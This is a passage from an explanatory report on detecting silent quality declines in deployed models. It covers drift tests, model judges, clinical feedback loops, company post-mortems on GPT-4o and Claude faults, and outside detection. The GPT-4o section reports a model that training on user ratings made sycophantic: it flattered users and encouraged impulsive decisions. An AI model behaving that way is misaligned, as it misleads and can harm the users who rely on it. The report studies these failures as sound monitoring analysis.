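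Hospitals have begun to use CUSUM on live models. A 2026 revision of *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports on an intensive-care model that predicts circulatory failure. The researchers tracked the gap in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. In early February 2026 the gap peaked at 0.311, and the CUSUM reached 0.231, just above its warning threshold of 0.225, before falling back. Such a brief, narrow crossing is a reason to investigate but little more.

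### Why input drift is a poor alarm

All the methods so far need scored outputs. Many operators test the inputs instead, but a change in the inputs does not always affect the error rate. If German messages grow from none to 20% of traffic, the error rate changes by 20% of the difference between the German and English error rates. If the chatbot handles both languages equally well, the error rate does not change. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example in which one of two classes shrinks from 70% of cases to 30% without harming a model that separates the classes well. Input tests will also miss concept drift, such as the new returns window.

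Large samples make alarms about harmless changes more likely. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million observations in each batch, a gap of just 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Small samples can cause false alarms. A popular industry measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts a variable into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) across them. Many teams raise an alarm at 0.2. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five detectors for 30 simulated days on data about people's incomes, with no drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. The likely reason is that chance alone gives a PSI of about 0.18 when 50 records are sorted into ten bins,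 so with 14 columns, at least one will probably exceed 0.2.

When Singh added real drift by shifting people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts. The study used one dataset and five random seeds. Its text describes a large drop in false alarms from the Bonferroni correction, but its detailed tables list identical counts with and without the correction. The PSI result is easier to trust because something like it follows from the arithmetic.

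Most evidence suggests that drift does not predict harm. *McUDI* (2024) examined two datasets from models that predict failures in computer systems and found no link between the number of inputs that had changed and whether the model had degraded. On one of the datasets, the KS test flagged 90% of the batches with real drift, but it also flagged nearly all the stable ones. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that common measures of distance between datasets did not reliably predict changes in accuracy under natural shifts. Input tests are still useful for catching broken data feeds and deciding which slices to score, but teams should respond to an alarm from one by measuring errors rather than rolling back the model.

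### When correct answers are late or missing

If the real outcome takes too long to observe, an operator can sometimes monitor an earlier one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 paper by Jean Feng and others, suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could monitor how well the model predicts survival at five days. This shortens the delay by 25 days but misses a decline that only affects later deaths.

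A model's own confidence is available immediately, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a simple way to estimate accuracy from it. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the baseline data. The operator finds the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 74% of next month's cases exceed 0.7, the method estimates an accuracy of 74%. It worked well on many test shifts, but the paper proves that no such method can work in general without assumptions about the model or the shift. When the returns window shrank, for example, the chatbot's confidence could have stayed the same while its accuracy fell. Confidence is also often too high on unfamiliar data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* found that average confidence exceeded accuracy, although confidence still predicted accuracy better than distances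 between datasets did.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas to settings without labels by tracking estimated errors instead of measured ones. According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), methods that use no true labels typically need many samples, and their false-alarm guarantees depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. This is a serious weakness because the calibration itself may have declined.

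For a language model, the usual substitute is a model judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most pipelines either treat the judge's grades as ground truth or apply rough corrections. The resulting bias is straightforward to calculate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity), error rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses as an illustration. Then

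score = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − accuracy) = 0.3 + 0.6 × accuracy

If a grader passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, and one that is right half the time scores 60%. The operator can recover the true accuracy by subtracting 0.3 from the score and dividing by 0.6, but this doesn't restore the information lost to grading errors. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% lowers the score by only 1.8 points, and detecting it takes about 8,600 graded outputs per version, instead of 2,900 with error-free grading.

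These error rates apply to only one judge. If a new judge rejects 80% of wrong answers instead of 70%, an unchanged system's score drops from 78% to 76%, which looks worse than the real 3-point decline did. Better judges won't eliminate the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges on pairs of answers and found that swapping the order of the two answers changed a small model's verdict in 32% of cases and stronger models' verdicts in 12 to 15%. Adding more judges helped little, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. One small model had an accuracy of 46.3% alone and 48.2% in a jury of five. *Who Drifted* proposes having the judge regularly grade the same set of anchor items, so that a change in their grades shows that the judge has changed rather than the system.

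The best compromise is probably to combine many model grades with a few human ones, as Zhang and colleagues do. Suppose the model judge grades 10,000 outputs and marks 22% as failures. People and the judge both grade another 500, where people find 20% failures and the judge finds 24%. The judge is 4 points too harsh, so the corrected estimate is 22% − 4% = 18%. The correction is right on average, however bad the judge is, provided the 500 are a random sample of the same traffic. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in a sequential test with the same kind of guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's, and report faster detection than with human labels alone.

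The reduction in human labels depends on how often the judge's labels match them. In this example, if the two differ on 10% of outputs, the operator needs roughly 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. If they differ on 30%, using the judge at full weight is worse than ignoring it, so the method lets the operator reduce the judge's weight.

### When the system changes the outcome

When a hospital alert leads to treatment that prevents a patient from deteriorating, the alert looks wrong in the records. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under standard care. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40%. Doctors treat these patients and prevent half of the deteriorations, so the records show only 20 and the measured value is 20%. If treatment later improves and prevents three-quarters, the measured value falls to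 10%, and a monitor would report a steep decline even though the model has not changed.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the size of this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity (the share of real cases the model catches) was about 40% below its true value, and the measured positive predictive value was about 65% below. They warn that a hospital could respond by replacing a model that is saving lives.

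An obvious alternative is to monitor only the patients who received standard care, since treatment did not alter their outcomes. But these are mostly low-risk patients, so overall accuracy among them can change just because doctors start to follow the model more closely. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, showed that a narrower question still has a valid answer. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, do about 30% have the event? The answer doesn't depend on how many patients at that score go untreated, provided that one of two conditions holds:

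- Among patients with the same score (and the same other recorded characteristics), the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Doctors do use information that is missing from the records, but the resulting bias stays constant. If untreated patients with a score of 30% always have a risk 5 points lower than other patients with that score, a rise in their event rate still indicates a real change.

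Feng and colleagues built a version of CUSUM for this setting. For every possible starting point, it adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes from that point on, and it raises an alarm when the largest total passes a limit. It estimates the baseline from past patients only and sets the limit by simulating many data streams in which nothing changes.

In the simulations, doctors' trust in the model made little difference to the delay when risk changed among both low-risk and high-risk patients, but heavy reliance on the model delayed the alarm substantially when risk changed most among high-risk patients. Doctors who relied heavily on it treated nearly everyone whose outcome would have revealed the problem. Retraining also delayed alarms. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, because the model had often recovered before enough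 evidence built up.

They also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. They froze the model and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, but the chart had started to climb in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these was the cause, and with a false-alarm probability of 20%, it could also have been due to chance.

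Randomising treatment would remove the bias, but it doesn't always speed up detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated a model that predicts readmission in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). Doctors in the simulation choose between a follow-up appointment and ordinary discharge. The researchers compared three monitoring criteria, using both randomised data and ordinary records for each. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, the less common choice. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without them, because some of those patients were assigned follow-up appointments instead.

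In the same simulations, a naive monitor that ignored the feedback was the fastest of all when the whole population changed, partly because the model's measured performance had already dropped as soon as doctors began to act on its predictions. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the methods that handled the feedback correctly, the most powerful checked whether the model's predictions were overconfident in any subgroup. It worked about equally well with ordinary records, but it will also raise an alarm if the model was overconfident in some small group from the start.

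Ansari and colleagues object that these tests tell a hospital that performance has changed but not by how much. They also argue that the tests weaken as trust grows, although in the simulations by Feng and colleagues this happened only when the change was concentrated in high-risk patients. Their own method adds the prevented cases back:

corrected predictive value = observed value + (cases prevented per patient / alerts per patient)

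In the example above, the correction gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the true figure. To use it, the hospital has to know how many cases the model's alerts prevented, which requires knowing how well the treatment works. If doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the records, the estimate may be wrong, and the hospital won't be able to tell from the data. So far Ansari and colleagues have tested the correction only in simulations.

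Feedback can also affect a model's inputs. The intensive-care model in *A global log for medical AI* relies partly on how recently doctors ordered laboratory tests, as a sign of how worried they are. If its alerts lead doctors to order more tests, the model may treat the effect of its own alerts as new evidence about the patient. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews methods for detecting whether a model caused a change in its own data, but those that rely on causal reasoning work only if the model's effect can be identified from the records. A more direct solution is to withhold the model's output for a random sample of patients. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once the model is part of standard care, because the patients without it may be worse off.

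## Why did AI companies miss declines that users noticed?

AI companies missed these declines mostly because their tests measured something other than what had got worse. The best evidence comes from three post-mortems, which are accounts that companies publish to explain a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the software that serves Claude, the company's family of language models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that reads, writes and runs code for programmers.

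The companies wrote all three accounts themselves. Outsiders can compare some of the dates with release notes, but they can't check the test results or the shares of traffic. Both companies also had an interest in presenting the problems as honest mistakes they had since fixed.

| Fault | Active | Share affected | What the company's checks showed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | Release 24–25 April 2025, rollback from 28 April | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT once the release was complete | Good evaluations and A/B test; some testers uneasy | User feedback and internal signals |
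| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, longer on some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | No clear drop | Investigation after user reports |
| Claude produced stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No figure | No clear drop | Same investigation |
| Claude lost its most probable words | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025, 12 September for one model | No figure | No clear drop | Same investigation, then further user reports |
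| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026, longer for some subscribers | No figure | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted | User complaints |
| Claude Code discarded its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour's break; no figure | Passed code reviews and tests | User reports |
| Claude Code had to write too briefly | 16 to 20 April 2026 | No figure | No drop in weeks of tests | A broader evaluation |

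### GPT-4o: good scores for a worse model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The problem began in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. Each change to the training had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

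Before release, the combined model generally did well on offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A small number of ordinary users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

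The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the test counts the change as an improvement. Adding more users to the test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

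Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and now calls that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He may be right, but a vague warning is easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and stopping every release that raised such doubts could block many improvements.

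OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was much faster than in the other two episodes, probably because the update reached everyone at once and a user could spot the flattery in a single conversation. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first statement, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

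### Claude: three faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three companies and offers it through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In August 2025, some users began to get worse answers even though the models' weights had not changed.

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming feature that would let the Sonnet 4 model take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, some short requests to the model went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

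Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the earlier request. Suppose 1,000 users send ten requests each, and 80 of the 10,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong server. If routing were random, about 77 users would get a bad answer, and nearly all of them would get just one. If it were perfectly sticky, eight users would get ten bad answers each. Average answer quality would be the same in both cases and, as the earlier arithmetic showed, barely lower than if no requests had been misrouted.

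The share of requests also gives little idea of how many people were affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Most of them may have seen only one odd answer. Others had a whole session of poor work while their colleagues saw nothing wrong, so user reports contradicted each other.

The second fault came from a configuration error on Anthropic's TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. From 25 August, the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

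### The workaround that hid another fault

The third fault reached users because engineers removed a piece of code that they no longer thought they needed. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, sets aside the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. Because the model is spread over many chips, finding the most probable tokens requires the chips to coordinate. The fault developed as follows:

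1. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether when the temperature was zero, a setting that should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround for this case.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to rounding. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so two parts of the program could disagree about which token was the most probable.
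3. Late that month they deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding, and they removed the workaround. The post-mortem dates this to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.
4. The workaround had been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this search return completely wrong results. Once the workaround was gone, those results affected what users saw.

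The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also changed with which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on a small model, Haiku 3.5, and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports then led it to do the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It later replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which turned out to slow the models much less than it once had.

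The engineers had good reason to remove the workaround, since they had repaired the fault it was there for. They didn't know it had a second effect. Comparing outputs with and without the workaround before release might have shown this, but only if the comparison happened to include the batch sizes where the effect appeared.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but none of them clearly showed the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if an agent writes a faulty line of code, sees the error message and corrects the line, it will still pass a benchmark that scores only the finished program, but the user will have seen the mistake and waited for the correction.

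Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the routing fault as resolved on 9 September. According to the later post-mortem, the repair was completed on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Amazon's, so some users may still have had the problem after it was listed as resolved.

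### Claude Code: three changes in six weeks

The spring 2026 faults were in the harness and the system prompt, and did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter delays on most tasks. In this case, the company did measure the decline but thought it was worth accepting. Many of the loudest complaints came from people doing long and difficult engineering work. The decline may have been larger on their tasks than on average, although Anthropic hasn't published results by difficulty. The company explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier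 to see, but most users stayed on medium.

The post-mortem dates the reversal to 7 April, 34 days after the change, but some subscribers waited longer. Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that high effort returned on 7 April for Team and Enterprise plans and for customers paying through the API or a cloud provider. According to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), subscribers on the individual Pro and Max plans got it back only in the week of 20 April. A copy of the release notes, NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, places that later fix one version after the release in which Anthropic says it had resolved everything. The notes for the original change, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, list Max subscribers among those affected, so the change lasted about seven weeks for them.

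The caching fault came from a change that Anthropic shipped on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. The servers cache recent text to avoid processing it again, but they discard it after a period of inactivity, which makes resuming an old session slow and expensive. The change was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the program removed old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

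The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. It forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The constant removals also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

Human and software reviews missed the fault, as did several kinds of automated test. It appeared only when a session sat idle for more than an hour and then continued for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff didn't see the problem even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the fault on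 10 April, 15 days after release.

The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to measure their effect and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

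The post-mortem doesn't give the number of questions or evaluations behind this figure. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but two models are less likely to show the same drop by chance. A narrower set of tests could easily miss a change of this size, as the earlier sample-size calculations showed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after the reversal. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the instruction that Anthropic says it withdrew, so both accounts could be true. The user also said that their own countermeasure worked. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's impression is weak evidence.

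### The argument with users

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reported that on 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that from late February the agent read fewer files before making changes, made more mistakes and needed more correction. She concluded that the tool had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

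Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said that a recent update had only hidden the model's reasoning, so saved transcripts would contain less of it even if the model reasoned as much as before. He also pointed out that the model had set the length of its own reasoning since 9 February, and that the default effort had been medium since early March. He wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the company had evaluated both changes carefully.

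Hidden reasoning could explain Laurenzo's finding that the model thought less. It can't explain why the agent read fewer files before an edit, because file reads and edits are visible whether or not the reasoning is hidden. A change in her team's work might explain the drop in file reads. Her dates are also hard to reconcile with the post-mortem, which dates the first of the three changes to 4 March. The February change to reasoning may have contributed, but the post-mortem doesn't discuss it.

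Some of the other public evidence was weak. VentureBeat describes a widely shared benchmark comparison in which Claude's accuracy appeared to fall from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Comparisons like this probably made the better complaints easier to dismiss.

On 11 April, the day after Anthropic fixed the caching fault, another employee wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims in circulation. That may have been accurate, since those claims were about deliberate sabotage of the model. But users still had no explanation of the caching fault. The changelog for the version with the fix lists dozens of other repairs and does not appear to mention this one.

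Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier messages, which had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident rather than a detailed explanation weeks later. Anthropic told Nolan that it had documented the causes in full. The post-mortem is detailed, but it doesn't address the complaint about Anthropic's communication in the weeks before.

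Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut quality to save computing power. The company says it never does this, and nobody has proved otherwise. But lower effort reduces the computation per task, and removing old reasoning was meant to do the same for resumed sessions. Anthropic said its main reason for both changes was to shorten delays. Outsiders can't tell how much saving computing power mattered.

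### How the causes compare

OpenAI did not measure the behaviour that had got worse. Anthropic's case was similar, since it found the drop caused by its brevity instruction as soon as it ran a broader set of evaluations. Running the existing tests on more outputs would have done little for OpenAI, and it might not have helped Anthropic either if the first tests didn't include the kind of task that suffered.

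In the routing and caching cases, the decline among affected users did not show in the average. A breakdown by server type would have made the routing fault much easier to see, and a breakdown by idle time might have revealed the caching fault. But an engineer in July 2025 would have had little reason to choose server type from among dozens of possible breakdowns.

Test conditions also differed from those of ordinary use. Anthropic's staff often used a newer version of Claude Code than the public had, with separate experiments running, and test sessions rarely include an hour's break. OpenAI's A/B test did involve real users on the real product, which suggests that realistic conditions aren't enough if the test measures the wrong thing.

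Overlapping changes made it hard to find a healthy baseline. Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, the only days without any of the three listed faults were those between 10 and 16 April, and many Max subscribers were still on medium effort then. Week-to-week comparisons would mostly have compared one faulty version with another. The overlap also made repairs look ineffective. A user whose effort level returned to high on 7 April could have kept complaining for three more days because of the caching fault.

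Privacy limits probably affected diagnosis more than detection. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. So in 2025 engineers knew people were unhappy but often couldn't examine the answers that had upset them. The restriction protects users, but it also makes the company depend on them to report bad answers.

In both Anthropic episodes, users began complaining near the start, but the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Some scepticism about such complaints is reasonable. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users also said GPT-4 had got worse in 2023, when OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. A company could chart complaints per thousand sessions for each version and platform,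 as it would any other error rate. A viral post can raise that rate when nothing has changed, so a jump would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a decline.

### What the companies promised, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
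- give expert testers more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

In September 2025, Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also planned to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It had already added tests for unexpected characters.

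After the Claude Code episode, it promised to:

- have more staff use exactly the version that the public has
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines
- use waiting periods, broader evaluations and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable
- give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the caching fault in a later test when it had this context (Opus 4.6 did not)
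- explain product decisions in more depth on a new public account.

The 2026 episode is the best available test of the promises Anthropic made in 2025. Less than six months after the company promised more sensitive evaluations, users complained again, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. But the 2025 remedies were mainly for serving faults, and they may have worked for those. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that its serving systems were healthy, whereas in 2025 it needed weeks to find the faults in them. Nobody outside the company can verify this, and the better evaluations may not be the reason for the faster diagnosis.

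Several of the remedies target the specific failure that prompted them. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after releasing a sycophantic model, and Anthropic added tests for stray characters after Thai words appeared in English answers. These tests should catch the same faults if they return. General measures, such as gradual releases and evaluations on live systems, are more likely to help with a new kind of fault, but they can miss faults too. Having more staff use the public version of Claude Code, for example, might not have exposed the caching fault, because the display change suppressed it there as well.

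Later evidence is limited. Anthropic's release notes for 25–29 May 2026 list a new model, Opus 4.8, with high effort as the default, so the company had kept to that decision for at least a month. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that requests to another model began failing more often than usual on 27 November 2026, and that the company announced a fix six minutes after its first notice. But failed requests are easy to count, so the incident is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic would notice a model that answered every request slightly worse.

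None of the three post-mortems sets a target for how quickly faults should be detected. To show that the remedies work, the companies could publish three dates for each later fault: when it began, when a monitor raised an alarm and when users first complained. If the alarms usually came before the complaints, that would be good evidence of improvement.

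## How can customers and outsiders detect a silent change?

Customers can find out fairly easily that something has changed, but it is harder to learn what changed and whether it did any harm. A business that rents a language model through an interface (an API) can see the text it sends and receives, but can't inspect the weights, the chips or the provider's logs. The same is true of a researcher who wants to repeat last year's experiment, or a regulator who assessed a model once and assumes that the provider still serves it.

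Several different events look much the same from outside:

- The provider changes the model by retraining or replacing its weights.
- The provider changes the serving system. It may quantize the model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save money, or send requests to the wrong servers, as Anthropic did in 2025.
- The provider changes the product around the model, such as the system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list three occasions in 2025 when users of X got the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

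Comparing different routes to the same model can help narrow down the source of a change. If a coding assistant gets worse at a set of tasks while its model does as well as before through the API, the product is the likely cause, as it was with Claude Code in spring 2026. If an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) behaves differently on a host's servers than on the customer's own machine, the host has changed the weights or the way it runs them. For a closed model, the best available comparison is usually the same model on another cloud.

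### What pinning a version fixes

Many providers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a model by a dated or numbered name instead of taking the newest one. This protects customers from planned upgrades. Willison reports in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number.

A provider can still change its serving system after a customer pins a model version. Willison wrote about an upgrade to Anthropic's serving software in August 2025 that made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, while the model's version number stayed the same. Pinning a model also doesn't pin the harness of a product such as Claude Code, which has its own version numbers.

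A pinned model name may not keep pointing to the same model either. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B. It recorded this in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would only have noticed different answers. In 2023 OpenAI published less than this about changes to ChatGPT. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison (2023) recounts telling a reporter that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story in that summer's dispute over whether GPT-4 was getting worse.

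### The ChatGPT study of 2023

That dispute centred on Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions by date, so the study compared two known releases and did not catch a hidden change. These are some of the results from the revised paper:

| Task | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
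|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Writes code that runs unedited and passes the tests (50 problems) | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Answers medical exam questions correctly (340) | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Answers questions that need several look-ups (7,405) | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly (100) | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |

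The study also measured how much answers vary when the model has not changed. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of questions in June than in March. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, was seriously flawed because it tested only prime numbers. On those, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, and these figures made the headline of Confino (2023), *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) describes how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite".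 Testing only primes therefore made the March version look nearly perfect and the June version nearly useless, although neither was really checking for divisors.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected more broadly that a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Later training can change which prompts work. They concluded that GPT-4 needed slightly different prompts but showed no evidence of lost capability.

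GPT-4's fall from 84% to 51% comes from the revised test, to which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. The March version got 98% of primes and 70% of composites right on that test. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used are even or end in 5, so a rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, which probably explains why they saw almost no correct answers on composites. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and thought the reasoning mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic mistakes. Even so, the test provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 lost any mathematical ability.

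GPT-4's behaviour clearly changed between March and June. In March, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it ignored the request, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The code results changed because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With these removed, 70% of its programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March.

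The newer model therefore wrote better code, but any customer's software that ran its replies unedited would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction between formatting and ability hardly helps that customer. It does affect the remedy, because a few lines of code can strip out formatting marks, whereas a loss of ability requires a different model.

### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

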